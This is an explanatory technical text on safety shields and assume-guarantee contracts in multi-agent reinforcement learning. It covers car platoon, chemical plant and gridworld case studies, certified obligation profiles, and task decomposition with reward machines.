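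Once agent $i$'s local shield is added, the agent observes only states in $\overline{\mathrm{obs}}_i(\varphi_i)$, by the first condition. Every global state that matches such an observation is in $\varphi_i$, so agent $i$'s promise also holds. The argument starts with agent 1, which assumes nothing, and repeats for each agent in turn, so all the promises hold.

Without the second condition, a shield that forbids every action would count as safe, since it allows no run that could go wrong. In the platoon, each agent chooses its own acceleration, so a joint action is available whenever every local shield allows its agent at least one action. If the shields all do so at the start, they continue to do so. But if a car starts at full speed just behind a stationary one, its shield allows no action.

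Taken literally, the first condition requires the most permissive shield for a set of promises in the whole system, which may again be too large to compute. But $R_i$ can be replaced by any simpler model that includes all of its behaviour. For a car in the platoon, it is enough to model the three variables the car observes, let the car ahead move in any way it can, and leave out collisions from behind. Extra behaviour in this model can make the shield stricter but not unsafe.

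The theorem also shows how this method avoids the main weakness of the product bound. Each shielded component satisfies its guarantee with probability 1, so the product of these probabilities is 1 for any number of components.

### Training in order of dependence

Safe agents still have to learn to drive well, which in the platoon means minimizing the sum of all observed gaps, so a good policy follows closely. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling train the agents one after another, which they call *cascading learning*.

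Agent $i$ depends on agent $j$ if changing only $j$'s policy can change the probability of what $i$ observes. The procedure first trains an agent that depends on no other agent and freezes its policy. It then does the same for an agent that depends only on frozen ones, and repeats this step until every agent is trained. Agents that have not yet been trained act at random within their shields. If the dependencies form a loop, the procedure stops with an error.

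The platoon trains from front to back, the reverse of the order in its contract. A car reacts to the car ahead, so it depends on that car's policy. It would also depend on the car behind if that car could hit it, which would create a loop. The shields remove this second dependency by preventing collisions.

The first result about cascading learning is that the agents train *in distribution*. For any policy of agent $i$, every sequence of local observations and actions is as likely during that agent's training as in the finished system. This holds because the agents that agent $i$ depends on already have their final policies, and changes in the others don't affect what it observes. The result solves non-stationarity for systems whose dependencies have no loops. It doesn't show that the agent finds a good policy in its training time. If someone later retrains a car near the front, the cars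 behind it also face conditions they did not train for.

The second result is that the final policies are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no agent's cost can be reduced without raising another's. This assumes that each agent has found its lowest-cost policy and that this policy is unique. The first agent's cost depends only on its own policy, so changing that policy would raise its cost. With the first agent's policy fixed, the same is true of the second agent, and so on.

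A Pareto optimal result can have a higher total cost than necessary. Suppose the first agent can choose between two policies, one of which lowers its own cost by 1 unit but raises the second agent's by 100. It chooses that policy, and the result is Pareto optimal even though the total is 99 units higher than it could be. In a platoon, a car that brakes and accelerates sharply to keep its own gap small may force the cars behind to leave more space. If both policies give the first agent the same cost, it may still pick the one that raises the second agent's by 100. The result is then not Pareto optimal, which is why the best policy has to be unique.

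### Results for the platoon

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling first tried to compute a single central shield for a platoon of three cars, two of them controlled by agents. They stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3 per cent complete. At that rate it would have taken more than 16 days. They then reduced the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres. Computing the central shield for this smaller problem took 78 minutes, while computing the distributed one took 3 seconds.

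For the full range of 200 metres, computing a local shield took 6.5 seconds. All nine agents could use the same shield because they have the same kind of observations and promises. A longer platoon would therefore not need more computation. The speed-up depends partly on this symmetry, but even computing nine separate shields would have taken only about a minute.

The learning experiments used 100-second training episodes. Each experiment was repeated ten times, and policies were evaluated on 1,000 episodes. The experiments compared cascading learning with a central policy that chose all nine accelerations at once under the same shields. They also included agents trained without shields by MAPPO, a widely used deep-learning algorithm for teams of agents. Cascading learning split the same total number of episodes evenly among its agents.

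Shielded agents that acted at random had an average cost of 71,871. The central policy was only slightly better, and more training did not improve it. Cascading learning lowered the average cost to 26,435. If the cars observe their gaps once a second, these costs correspond to average gaps of about 80 metres for random agents and 29 metres for cascading learning.

The best MAPPO policy had a lower cost than either, at 16,854, or an average gap of about 19 metres. Its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling gave MAPPO a penalty of 1,600 for every step after it reached an unsafe state. They had started with a penalty of 100 and doubled it until safety began to get worse. The policies became safer with training, but a significant number of violations remained, and the penalties often pushed the cost above 100,000 even at the end. The shielded agents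 had no violations during evaluation.

The central and cascading policies had the same shields, so comparing them shows the benefit of splitting up the learning problem. The comparison with MAPPO is harder to interpret because MAPPO used neural networks with default settings, whereas the other agents used a method that divides the state space into finer and finer regions. The researchers also trained MAPPO only without shields, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the shields, the training order or the learning method.

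### A chemical plant

The second case study is a simulated plant with ten production units, each with a storage tank. Units pass material to one another and finally to two consumers, whose demand changes periodically. A unit can also buy material from outside at a price that varies over time. Each agent sees the time and its own tank, and every half second it opens or closes each of three inflows. It cannot stop material from flowing out. The inflow settings give eight combinations per unit and about a billion for the whole plant (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling count nine per unit).

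No tank may reach its capacity of 50 litres, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty. Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier may not deliver enough to meet the demand, so the units that feed it must also have material.

The contract is therefore stricter than the original requirement. Every tank must stay above 0 and below 50 litres, including the eight that the original requirement allowed to run empty. Units 1 to 3 guarantee this without any assumptions, units 4 and 5 assume that units 1 to 3 don't run empty, and the chain continues to units 9 and 10. The extra guarantees make the local shields possible, but they also forbid some harmless behaviour, such as emptying tank 1 while the later tanks are nearly full.

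The units have different numbers of outflows, so they could not all use the same shield. Two types of shield were enough, and computing them took less than a second.

As in the platoon, training runs in the opposite direction to the guarantees. As long as the upstream tanks never run empty, their exact levels don't affect what unit 9 receives. But the amount that downstream units take affects the units upstream. Units 9 and 10 therefore train first, and units 1 to 3 last.

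The table gives the lowest costs in the two case studies:

| Training method | Shields | Platoon | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central policy | yes | slightly below 71,871 | 292 |
| Cascading learning | yes | 26,435 | 172 |
| MAPPO | no | 16,854 | 291 |

In the plant, cascading learning had the lowest cost and was also proven safe. Agents there save money mainly by taking free material from other units and buying when prices are low, and they can do both without letting a tank run empty or overflow. In the platoon, every metre of distance adds to the penalty, so a policy that risks an accident can reduce its penalty a lot.

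### When the dependencies form a loop

Cascading learning and the shield theorem each require an order without loops. If only the learning dependencies form a loop, the agents can still train at the same time under their shields. The shields keep them safe whatever policies they follow, but each agent must again learn while its neighbours' policies change.

If the promises themselves form a loop, the theorem no longer applies. A designer can sometimes break the loop by asking one agent for a promise it can keep without help, as with the agent that keeps its bit at 0. No intersection in the two-way traffic grid can make such a promise, so the grid needs a method that does not rely on an order, such as the one by Adalat and colleagues.

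## Can agents be kept safe when each depends on the others?

Adalat and colleagues start from an example much like the two-bit system. At every step, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. The team earns the most when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each agent's shield has to guard against anything the other agent might do, both shields forbid 1, and the team never gets the best reward.

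A central shield could permit all three safe pairs, but it would have to coordinate the two agents' choices. Separate shields give each agent its own set of permitted actions, so they always permit every combination of actions from those sets, called a *rectangle*. The largest safe rectangles here are {0,1} × {0} and {0} × {0,1}, so someone has to decide which agent is restricted to action 0. Only {0,1} × {0} contains the best pair.

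### Right of way

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues (2021) used either one central shield for a team or several "factored" shields, each responsible for only some of the agents at any step. Both kinds need communication while the agents act. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis removed this need by splitting a central shield beforehand into "factorised" shields, one per agent.

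Their algorithm starts with one safe joint action and adds individual actions in an arbitrary order. From (0,0), it ends with {0,1} × {0} if it considers the first agent's actions first, and with {0} × {0,1} if it considers the second agent's first. Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent the "right of way". The algorithm ignores reward, so its choice of agent may exclude the pair of actions with the highest reward.

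The factorised shields forbade little on average, but they were stricter when the agents were close together, which is where coordination matters. In one test, two agents had to swap places on a grid without colliding. Of their 25 joint actions (five actions per agent), the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 and the factorised shields 22.07. These averages include many states in which the agents are far apart and can do almost anything. Agents with either kind of shield had no collisions in evaluation, and neither kind consistently led to more reward.

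Even for two agents, the central shield that the method needs first had 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicate and unreachable ones.

### One obligation per agent

Adalat and colleagues decide who gives way by giving each agent a local obligation. They write the obligations in the safety part of temporal logic, which includes "always", "at the next step" and "weak until" ("$a$ until $b$, or $a$ forever if $b$ never happens"). They call a complete set of obligations, one per agent, a contract or a profile. "Profile" is the clearer name, because the set gives every agent a contract of its own. Agent $i$ has the guarantee $\varphi_i$ and assumes that all the others meet theirs:

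$$\Big\langle \bigwedge_{j\neq i}\varphi_j \Big\rangle\; i\; \langle \varphi_i\rangle.$$

In the example, the state records the last pair of choices, starting with (0,0). The first agent has no obligation, written ⊤, and the second agent's obligation is "always choose 0". Together these imply the global requirement that the agents never both choose 1.

The method then turns each obligation into an automaton with bad states that it can never leave. The second agent's automaton has two states, *kept* and *broken*. The first agent's automaton has only one state because its obligation, ⊤, cannot be broken.

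Next, the method combines the environment with all the automata into a *product*. Each product state consists of one environment state and one state from each automaton. The example has four environment states, one automaton state for the first agent and two for the second, so its product has $4 \times 1 \times 2 = 8$ states.

The last step is the same backward computation as for a single shield, but with rectangles in place of single actions. It starts with the set $X$ of all product states and repeats

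$$W_0=X,\qquad W_{k+1}=\{\,x:\ \text{no obligation is broken in } x \text{ and some rectangle leads only to } W_k\,\}$$

until the set stops changing. The result is called the greatest fixed point because it is the largest set that the step leaves unchanged.

In the example, the first round removes the four states in which the second agent's automaton is in *broken*. From each of the other four, any rectangle in which the second agent chooses 0 leads back to states in *kept*. The second round therefore removes nothing, and the computation stops.

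Adalat and colleagues certify a profile if its obligations together imply the global requirement and the starting state is in the final set. This profile meets both conditions. In each remaining state, the method chooses a rectangle that leads only to the final set and gives each agent its own side as a local shield. If several rectangles qualify, it chooses the one with the most individual actions, breaking ties first by the number of joint actions and then by a fixed order. Here it chooses {0,1} × {0}, so the first agent may choose 0 or 1 and the second must choose 0, which makes the best pair available again.

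### When neither agent can promise first

The ordered rule would also work in this example, because the second agent can choose 0 whatever the first one does. It would not work in a small version of the traffic grid. Two neighbouring intersections each have a short or a long queue, and at every step each agent either serves its queue or skips it. A queue is short at the next step only if its agent serves it now and the neighbouring queue is short now. Both agents have the obligation "my queue always stays short". Neither can guarantee this on its own, because if its neighbour skips once, the neighbour's queue becomes long, and its own queue becomes long one step later.

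The product has four environment states and two automaton states for each agent, or 16 states in total. The first round keeps only the four states where neither automaton is in *broken*. In three of these, a queue is long. These three cannot occur in a real run, because the automaton would have registered the long queue, but the computation still covers them. The second round removes them, since a long queue floods the neighbouring one at the next step. In the remaining state, both queues are short and stay short if both agents serve, so the third round removes nothing.

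This profile passes, with the rectangle {serve} × {serve}, if both queues start short. It fails if either queue starts long, because that queue's obligation is already broken in the starting state.

### Why the circular argument is valid

In their soundness theorem, Adalat and colleagues prove that if the agents of a certified profile take only actions that their local shields allow, every obligation holds at every step, and so does the global requirement. The proof is by induction over time. The starting state is in the final set by the second condition for certification. If the system is in the final set at step $t$, every combination of allowed actions keeps it there at step $t+1$, whatever random event occurs. No state in the final set has a broken obligation.

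One agent's failure doesn't excuse the other's, because the first round removes from the set every state in which any obligation is broken. Two components that copy each other's output within the same step therefore can't pass if both fail. The obligations are all safety properties, so they don't include promises without a deadline, such as those of the two robots in the corridor.

The agents can choose at the same instant, without knowing each other's next action, because the method checks every combination in the rectangle. They do rely on each other to stay within their local shields. If one agent malfunctions and takes a forbidden action, the theorem no longer applies to any of them.

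This method proves a property of the whole system in one computation, then divides the permitted actions among the agents. McMillan's circular rule instead uses a separate local proof for each component.

### What each agent has to observe

The chosen rectangle depends on the state of the whole product, and an agent may see only part of that state. Adalat and colleagues therefore require *local mask identifiability*, which means that each agent must be able to compute its own set of allowed actions from its past observations and the identity of the current profile. It doesn't need to know the other agents' sets.

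This condition is separate from certification, so a profile can pass certification and still be unusable. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives an example in which two agents each choose between actions $a_0$ and $a_1$. They must choose the same action in state $s_0$ and different actions in $s_1$, but only the first agent can tell the states apart. The solution is for the second agent always to choose $a_0$ and for the first to choose $a_0$ in $s_0$ and $a_1$ in $s_1$.

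Adalat and colleagues' tie-break would miss this solution. Each safe rectangle contains a single pair, so the method chooses by the fixed order, in which the first agent's actions are compared first. This gives the first agent the same action in both states. The second agent then needs a different action in each state, but it can't tell which state it is in. Giving the second agent the obligation "always choose $a_0$" would fix this by ruling out the other rectangles. Obligations can therefore make up for limited observation as well as determine which agent gives way.

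No algorithm can always find local shields, or show that none exist, when the agents' observations differ. Melcer and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying many logical conditions at once, to choose the rectangles for all states together. The method sometimes fails to find suitable shields that exist. They tested it in a grid world where two agents see only adjacent squares and have to move at every step. Each agent has a flashlight that reveals the other within five squares for one step and then has to recharge. On a 6 by 6 grid with a recharge time of five steps, agents with memoryless local shields had an average return of −20.6. The average was 56.0 when the shields remembered one earlier step, compared with 81.6 for a central shield.

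Even shields with a longer memory can fail to find a safe action. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* reports tests with three agents on a crowded 4 by 4 grid, where the agents picked at random among the actions their shields allowed. The agents never collided, but when each saw only one square in every direction, the paper's less restrictive type of shield had no safe action to offer in 41.4 per cent of runs. This fell to 2.2 per cent when they saw two squares.

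### A library of certified profiles

In the two-choice example, the profile in which the first agent always chooses 0 is also safe, but it rules out the best pair. Certification doesn't show which profile leads to more reward, so Adalat and colleagues certify many profiles before training and choose among them while the agents learn. A program generates candidate obligations from short formulas and keeps every profile that passes.

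The choice is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each certified profile is one machine. The agents train with a profile for a block of five or ten episodes, and the average team reward in that block is its payoff. After trying every profile once, the algorithm picks the one with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_C+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+\max\{1,N\})}{N_C}},$$

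where $\hat\mu_C$ is the average payoff of profile $C$, $N_C$ is the number of blocks it has had, and $N$ is the total for all profiles. The second term favours profiles with little data. Suppose that $\beta = 1$, that one profile has averaged 5.0 over ten blocks, and that another has averaged 4.6 over two. Their scores are about 5.51 and 5.73, so the algorithm tries the second profile again.

The payoffs also change as the agents improve, so old results become misleading. The algorithm multiplies all earlier counts and payoffs by 0.95 after each block, which halves the weight of a result after about 14 blocks.

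These choices cannot make the system unsafe, because every profile in the library has its own proof. A second theorem guarantees this when every episode starts in a state that the profile's certificate covers and uses the same profile throughout. The second condition matters because a state that is safe under one profile may break an obligation of another. For example, if the first agent has already chosen 1, it can no longer meet the obligation "always choose 0".

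The agents also have to switch profiles together. If the first agent still follows the profile in which the second gives way, while the second has switched to the one in which the first gives way, both are free to choose 1. Adalat and colleagues have the agents communicate between blocks to agree on the profile, and they need no messages during an episode. But a lost message between blocks could make the next episode unsafe.

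A third theorem concerns reward. If some profile in the library permits an optimal safe policy, the best reward available through the library equals the best safe reward overall. This follows because every policy in the library is safe, so none can do better than an optimal safe policy, and the library includes one. If the library instead contains only the profile in which the first agent always chooses 0, the team stays safe but can never earn the best reward. The theorem doesn't show that training finds an optimal safe policy. The bandit algorithm has no convergence proof here, and its payoffs depend on how well the agents have learned so far.

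A more restrictive profile can be better for training than the one that allows the most actions. If a profile allows only the best pair of actions, the agents don't have to learn to coordinate on that pair by trial and error, as they would under a looser profile.

### Tests in six environments

Adalat and colleagues tested fifteen variants of learning algorithms in six simulated environments. Eight had no shield, five had ordinary or central shields, and two used certified profiles. Each setting had three runs of a million steps. Pressure Plate had three agents, and every other environment had two. "Ordinary shields" in the table are local shields that account for any behaviour by the other agents. The second-to-last column gives the number of retained profiles whose obligations are stricter than the global requirement.

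| Environment | Forbidden | Profiles considered | Certified | Stricter | Ordinary shields exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | gap too small or too large | 12,001 | 22 | 1 | yes |
| Flatland (railway) | deadlocked trains | 4,097 | 337 | 2 | yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | trying to load food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 | 1 | yes |
| Connector (routing) | blocking a reserved route | 4,097 | 81 | 1 | no |
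| Pressure Plate | runner cut off behind a door | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| RWARE (warehouse) | obstructing a robot with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | 0 | no |

Pressure Plate shows why ordinary shields fail in three of the environments. Two agents open doors by standing on plates, and a third, the runner, must go through the doors to reach a goal. Until it gets there, it must always have a way back. If the runner's shield has to allow for anything the other two might do, it can never let the runner through a door, because the agent on the plate might walk away. In the certified profile, the other two guarantee that they will stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

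Adalat and colleagues report the rewards only as curves. According to their summary, profiles improved on ordinary shields wherever these were available, and the rewards approached those of a shielded central policy. For Pressure Plate, they gave the ordinary shield a substitute rule that never lets the runner enter the doors. The goal lies beyond the doors, so the runner cannot reach it under this rule. The comparison therefore shows that the promises are useful, but not how well the method does against a capable competitor. For RWARE and Connector, they left out the ordinary shields and compared the method only with the shielded central policy.

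They didn't test Melcer and colleagues' factorised shields either. Their algorithm also lets one agent give way to another, and it could find the best pair in the two-choice example if it happened to consider the agents in the right order. The results therefore don't show whether choosing obligations works better than splitting a central shield.

The experiments are also a weak test of the bandit algorithm. Pressure Plate had only one certified profile, so the algorithm had no choice to make. The researchers kept at most two profiles with stricter obligations in any environment. In RWARE they kept none, which suggests that checking the agents' actions jointly was enough there without extra obligations.

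### The cost of checking everything at once

The agents act separately, but certification covers the whole system. Its product has

$$|S|\cdot|Q_1|\cdots|Q_n|$$

states, where $S$ is the set of global environment states and $Q_i$ the set of states of agent $i$'s automaton. For the traffic grid, nine automata with two states each multiply the $10^9$ environment states by 512, to about $5 \times 10^{11}$.

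The computation is no easier than for a central shield. A rectangle may contain just one joint action, so a state stays in the set whenever a central controller could meet all the obligations from there. The final set is therefore the same as a central shield would have for those obligations. The method must repeat this computation for every candidate profile whose obligations imply the global requirement.

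The number of candidate profiles also grows exponentially with the number of agents. RWARE has 1,369 profiles, or $37^2$, which would fit 37 possible obligations for each of its two robots. With ten robots, the same 37 options would give nearly $5 \times 10^{15}$ profiles. Adalat and colleagues cap the search, and in four of the six environments it reached its cap of 4,096 or 12,000 profiles (the counts in the table are one higher). The search may stop before it reaches a suitable profile.

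Adalat and colleagues reply that choosing among profiles doesn't materially lengthen training. In Car Platoon, for example, one learning algorithm took an average of 0.73 hours with certified profiles and 0.77 hours with ordinary shields. But these times exclude building the library, which is where the exponential growth occurs. The researchers don't report certification times or product sizes, or test how either grows with the number of agents. They use a simplified finite model of each environment, which reduces $|S|$, and they plan to look for ways to find good profiles without trying every one. This would require fewer checks, but each check would still cover the whole product.

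The platoon task shows how much this limits the method. Adalat and colleagues used two controlled cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and a maximum gap of 20, whereas the ordered method of Brorholt and colleagues handled nine controlled cars and gaps of up to 200 metres. The ordered method needs much less computation when the promises can be put in order.

If the agents depend on each other in a loop, one could still try to keep the checks local by using induction over time, as in McMillan's rule. *VACS* (2026) outlines such an approach for agents that reason in text. Each agent's shield assumes that the other agents respect theirs. To justify this assumption, the approach checks every shield locally, checks that their interfaces are compatible, and uses induction over synchronized rounds.

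All these proofs depend on the model of the environment. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their simplified models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, proposes learning the shields when neither a model nor a safety specification is available, though only for cooperating agents that can observe the full state.

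## How is a team task divided into contracts and assigned to agents?

In a platoon, every agent acts at every step and must keep its promise throughout, but many team tasks proceed in stages. For example, one robot must press a plate to open a gate before another can drive through. A contract for a stage describes how the stage may begin and how it must end.

The simplest case has a single agent that switches from one policy to the next. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) studies this case in a labyrinth of rooms, some containing lava. The agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom left corner with a probability of at least 0.95, and it fails if it touches lava. Each subtask is to cross one room and has its own policy.

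### Entry and exit conditions

Each subtask has an *entry set* of states where it may begin, an *exit set* of states where it counts as complete, and a time limit. Its contract assumes that the policy starts in the entry set, and guarantees that from every state in that set the policy reaches the exit set in time with probability at least $p$. If the entry set is a doorway, and the policy succeeds 99 per cent of the time from the left half and 80 per cent of the time from the right half, then $p$ can be at most 0.8.

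Neary and colleagues also require that, for every pair of subtasks, the exit set of one either lies entirely inside the entry set of the other or doesn't overlap with it. If the exit set were a doorway and only half of it belonged to the next subtask's entry set, the next policy could take over after some successful crossings but not others.

Each contract makes assumptions only about the state at the handover, which is already fixed when the subtask begins. The reasoning therefore can't be circular, even if a route passes through the same room twice.

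### Sharing out the risk of failure

To plan a route, Neary and colleagues build a *high-level model*, a small MDP in which each action is a whole subtask. The model groups labyrinth states from which the same subtasks can start into a single state. Subtask $c$ leads to its exit with probability $p_c$ and otherwise to a permanent failure state. A policy for this model determines which rooms to cross.

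The paper's main theorem is that if every subtask policy meets its contract, the agent reaches the goal in the real labyrinth with at least the probability the model predicts. The proof applies the product bound for fixed sequences of subtasks to each route through the model and sums the results.

For a chain of three subtasks, the model predicts $p_1p_2p_3$. If the whole chain has to succeed with probability 0.95 and the subtasks share the risk equally, each needs

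$$0.95^{1/3}\approx 0.983.$$

When there are several routes, an optimiser has to choose the route and the requirements together. Let $x(s,c)$ be the expected number of times that the agent starts subtask $c$ in high-level state $s$. For every state other than the goal and the failure state,

$$\sum_{c} x(s,c)\;=\;[s=s_0]\;+\sum_{(s',c')\text{ leading to }s} x(s',c')\,p_{c'}.$$

The left side is the expected number of times the agent leaves $s$, and the right side is the expected number of times it arrives there, counting the start as one arrival at $s_0$. The optimiser minimises the sum of all the $p_c$ while keeping the expected number of arrivals at the goal at or above 0.95. In the chain, the three values of $x$ are $1$, $p_1$ and $p_1p_2$, so the expected number of arrivals at the goal is $p_1p_2p_3$. For a given product, the sum is smallest when all factors are equal, which again gives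 0.983 for each. A subtask that the route doesn't use gets a requirement of 0. Minimising the sum also favours routes with few subtasks, since each subtask on the route adds nearly 1.

After some training, the optimizer runs again with the measured success rates. It now minimizes the total gap between the success rates the contracts require and those the policies achieve. A policy's required rate may not fall below its measured rate, because the policy already achieves that rate. Once a policy has used up its training budget, its required rate may not exceed the measured rate either.

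Suppose that the first policy in the chain uses up its budget at 0.97. The other two then need

$$\sqrt{0.95/0.97}\approx 0.990$$

each. If the second has already reached 0.995, the third needs only 0.984. If the first had stopped at 0.94, even two perfect policies could not have saved the chain, and the agent would have needed another route.

### What happened in the labyrinth

The labyrinth has 1,600 states and twelve subtasks. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and each action has a 10 per cent chance of producing the effect of a different one. Neary and colleagues trained the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common deep-learning algorithm. In each round, they trained the subtask with the largest gap for 50,000 steps, up to a limit of 500,000, and then estimated its success rate from 300 runs.

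The optimiser first chose the route straight down, which has four subtasks and passes through the lava. After 600,000 training steps in total, it required a success probability of 1.00 from two of the policies and 0.97 from the other two. This matches the arithmetic above, where two policies that share the whole risk need $\sqrt{0.95}\approx 0.975$ each. But the policy for the top lava room had reached only 0.88 when its training budget ran out, so no route through that room could succeed with a higher probability. The optimiser then switched to five other subtasks that avoid the lava and required 0.99 for each. Once their policies met this requirement, the measured success rate of the whole system rose above 0.95. The algorithm never trained policies for rooms that neither route needed.

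In ten repetitions with different random seeds, the policy for the lava room sometimes reached about 0.8 and sometimes failed to learn the crossing at all, but all ten runs met the overall requirement by 1.4 million steps. A single policy for the entire labyrinth needed about 30 million steps. Neary and colleagues call this comparison unfair because their method is given the doorways in advance, while the single policy is trained without them.

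Results were similar in a version with continuous movement, where the agent rolls a ball through the labyrinth. In both versions, the starting states were drawn at random from the entry sets. This measures a typical success rate, but the theorem requires the lowest one.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023), the longer version of the paper, extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their surroundings, for example through a camera. The theorem assumes that each policy can still detect when it has reached its exit set. The longer version also reuses trained policies in new tasks. In one case, the high-level model correctly predicted, before the agent had taken a step in the new environment, that a new combination of policies would meet its requirement.

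### Reward machines

A system with several agents also needs a way to decide which agent does which part of the task. A popular starting point is a *reward machine*, a task automaton that reads events and gives the agent a reward when it makes progress. In the version used for teams, the only reward is 1 for completing the task.

Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divide the team's reward machine among the agents. Each agent gets a list of the events that concern it, and its local machine merges all states that differ only by events outside the list. If the local machines running together allow exactly the same sequences of events as the original, the team completes its task exactly when every agent completes its own part. An algorithm can check this condition, but the designer has to choose the lists. Each agent then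 trains alone, and the simulator supplies its teammates' events at random. Separate training relies on the assumption that no agent's movements affect another's.

The lists are often hard to choose when an event occurs more than once. Suppose the team must press a yellow plate, then a red one, then the yellow one again. If the first agent's list contains only "yellow" and the second agent's only "red", the first local machine requires two yellow presses and the second requires one red press. Together they would also accept red, yellow, yellow, so the check fails. Adding "red" to the first list fixes the division, but then the first agent's machine has to track the entire task.

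### Numbering the events

Klukas and Neary avoid the problem by labeling each occurrence of an event with the state of the task automaton in which it occurs. If the automaton for the three presses has the states 0, 1, 2 and 3, the events become $Y_0$, $R_1$ and $Y_2$. One agent can then be responsible for $Y_0$ and another for $Y_2$.

Each numbered event gets a small automaton with three states. The event is *active* when the team is in the event's source state, where it can happen now. It is *armed* when the team is in any other state from which it can still reach that source state, since the team may need the event later. It is *resolved* in all remaining states, since the team can no longer need it. The automaton reads the event itself and any other event that changes the event's status.

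For the three presses, the construction gives:

| Event | Armed in | Active in | Resolved in | Events its automaton reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y_0$ | – | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | $Y_0$ |
| $R_1$ | 0 | 1 | 2, 3 | $Y_0$, $R_1$ |
| $Y_2$ | 0, 1 | 2 | 3 | $R_1$, $Y_2$ |

At the start, the first automaton is active and the other two are armed. Only $Y_0$ can happen, because each of the other events needs its own automaton to be active. When it does, the first automaton becomes resolved and the second becomes active. The third doesn't read $Y_0$, so it stays armed. The red press then resolves $R_1$ and activates $Y_2$, and the second yellow press resolves $Y_2$. Three automata with three states each have 27 combinations, but only four can occur, one for each state of the original task.

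Alternative plans work the same way. If a shortcut led directly from state 0 to state 3, taking it would resolve all three events at once, and the automata for those events would also read the shortcut event.

Klukas and Neary prove in their decomposition theorem that these small automata together always rebuild the original task automaton exactly, apart from the names of the states. The proof has two main steps. First, different states always give different combinations of active automata, because every state except the final one has at least one outgoing event, whose automaton is active only in that state. Second, an event can happen only in its source state, just as in the original, because its own automaton must be active. The designer therefore doesn't have to search for suitable lists or check them afterwards.

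The theorem requires a deterministic task automaton with a single final state, which must be accepting. Every state must be reachable from the start, and the final state must be reachable from every other state. A permanent failure state such as *overflowed* breaks the last condition, so the designer has to leave out the transitions that would lead to it. The theorem shows that the team has finished once the right events have happened, but not that any agent can make them happen.

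### The contract and its hidden assumptions

A contract in Klukas and Neary's framework is a tuple

$$C=(X,\;\mathcal{A},\;t,\;p,\;\mu).$$

$X$ is a set of numbered events, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines their three-state automata. For each event, $t$ sets a time limit and $p$ a required success probability. The last entry, $\mu$, is a possibly randomized rule for choosing the next event when several are possible. The contract doesn't specify an agent. Any agent, or in principle any group of agents, that can meet the requirements may take it on.

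The tuple has no separate place for an assumption. The assumptions appear in the definition of the success probability of a policy for event $\alpha$ in state $u$:

$$\inf_{s\,\in\,I(u)}\;\Pr\big(\alpha\text{ happens within time }t\;\big|\;\text{start in }s,\text{ all other agents idle}\big).$$

The first assumption is that the policy starts in the entry set $I(u)$. This set contains all states in which an event leading to $u$ has just happened, regardless of which agent caused it. If $u$ is the first state, the set also contains the team's starting state. If the rook takes over a plate from the knight, a later policy still meets its contract if it succeeds from every state in the entry set.

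Taken literally, the definition also includes states that can never occur. A previous event caused by the knight doesn't determine where the rook is, so the rook's entry set may contain positions behind closed gates. A single position from which the rook cannot succeed reduces the minimum to 0. In their experiments, Klukas and Neary therefore start only from entry states that the team can reach. But assigning a new agent to an earlier event can change which states are reachable, so the later policies may have to be tested again.

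The second assumption is that all other agents idle without interfering. Each agent needs an idle policy under which it neither changes the environment nor affects the agents that are working. In Klukas and Neary's gridworld, Chess-Maze, an idle agent stays where it is, and several agents may share a square. An idle knight therefore keeps its plate pressed and never blocks the rook. The assumption would be false in a corridor only one robot wide, where an idle robot could block the way.

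Idling also removes non-stationarity, because the teammates do nothing while a policy trains.

### Assigning, training and reassigning

Klukas and Neary extend the labyrinth's optimiser so that it also chooses an agent for each event. For every pair of agent and event, the method records a success rate, which is 0 until the pair has had some training. It then repeats four steps:

1. The optimiser chooses a route, an agent for each event on it and the required success probabilities, so that the total gap between required and measured success is as small as possible.
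2. The pairs with the largest gaps train, up to ten of them per round.
3. The method measures their success rates again, with 128 runs for each pair.
4. If a pair has used up its training budget, its success rate counts as final.

Some assignments are impossible. For example, if a gate opens only while one agent stands on the yellow plate and another stands on the blue one, the knight can't be assigned both plates. The designer excludes such assignments in advance.

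The team's target is a fraction of the best possible discounted return, such as 95 per cent. No successful run can earn more than the best possible return, so meeting this target implies a success probability of at least 95 per cent, provided that the success rates of the individual events are correct. A longer route needs an even higher success probability because its reward arrives later.

Chess-Maze has a king, a knight and a rook that move as in chess. They have to press coloured plates to open gates until the king can reach the throne, and there are two routes. Any move has a 20 per cent chance of going to a random neighbouring square instead, and an agent that enters lava can no longer act. The table shows the measured success rates of the agents chosen for some of the events, at five points in training. The contracts required rates between 0.97 and 1 throughout. A dash means the plan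 at that point didn't include the event.

| Event | 0.94 million steps | 1.31 million | 1.88 million | 2.50 million | 2.75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper route: first yellow press | 0.01 | – | – | – | – |
| Upper route: throne | 0.55 | – | – | – | – |
| Lower route: first blue press | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Lower route: red press | – | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lower route: second blue press, before yellow | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.98 |
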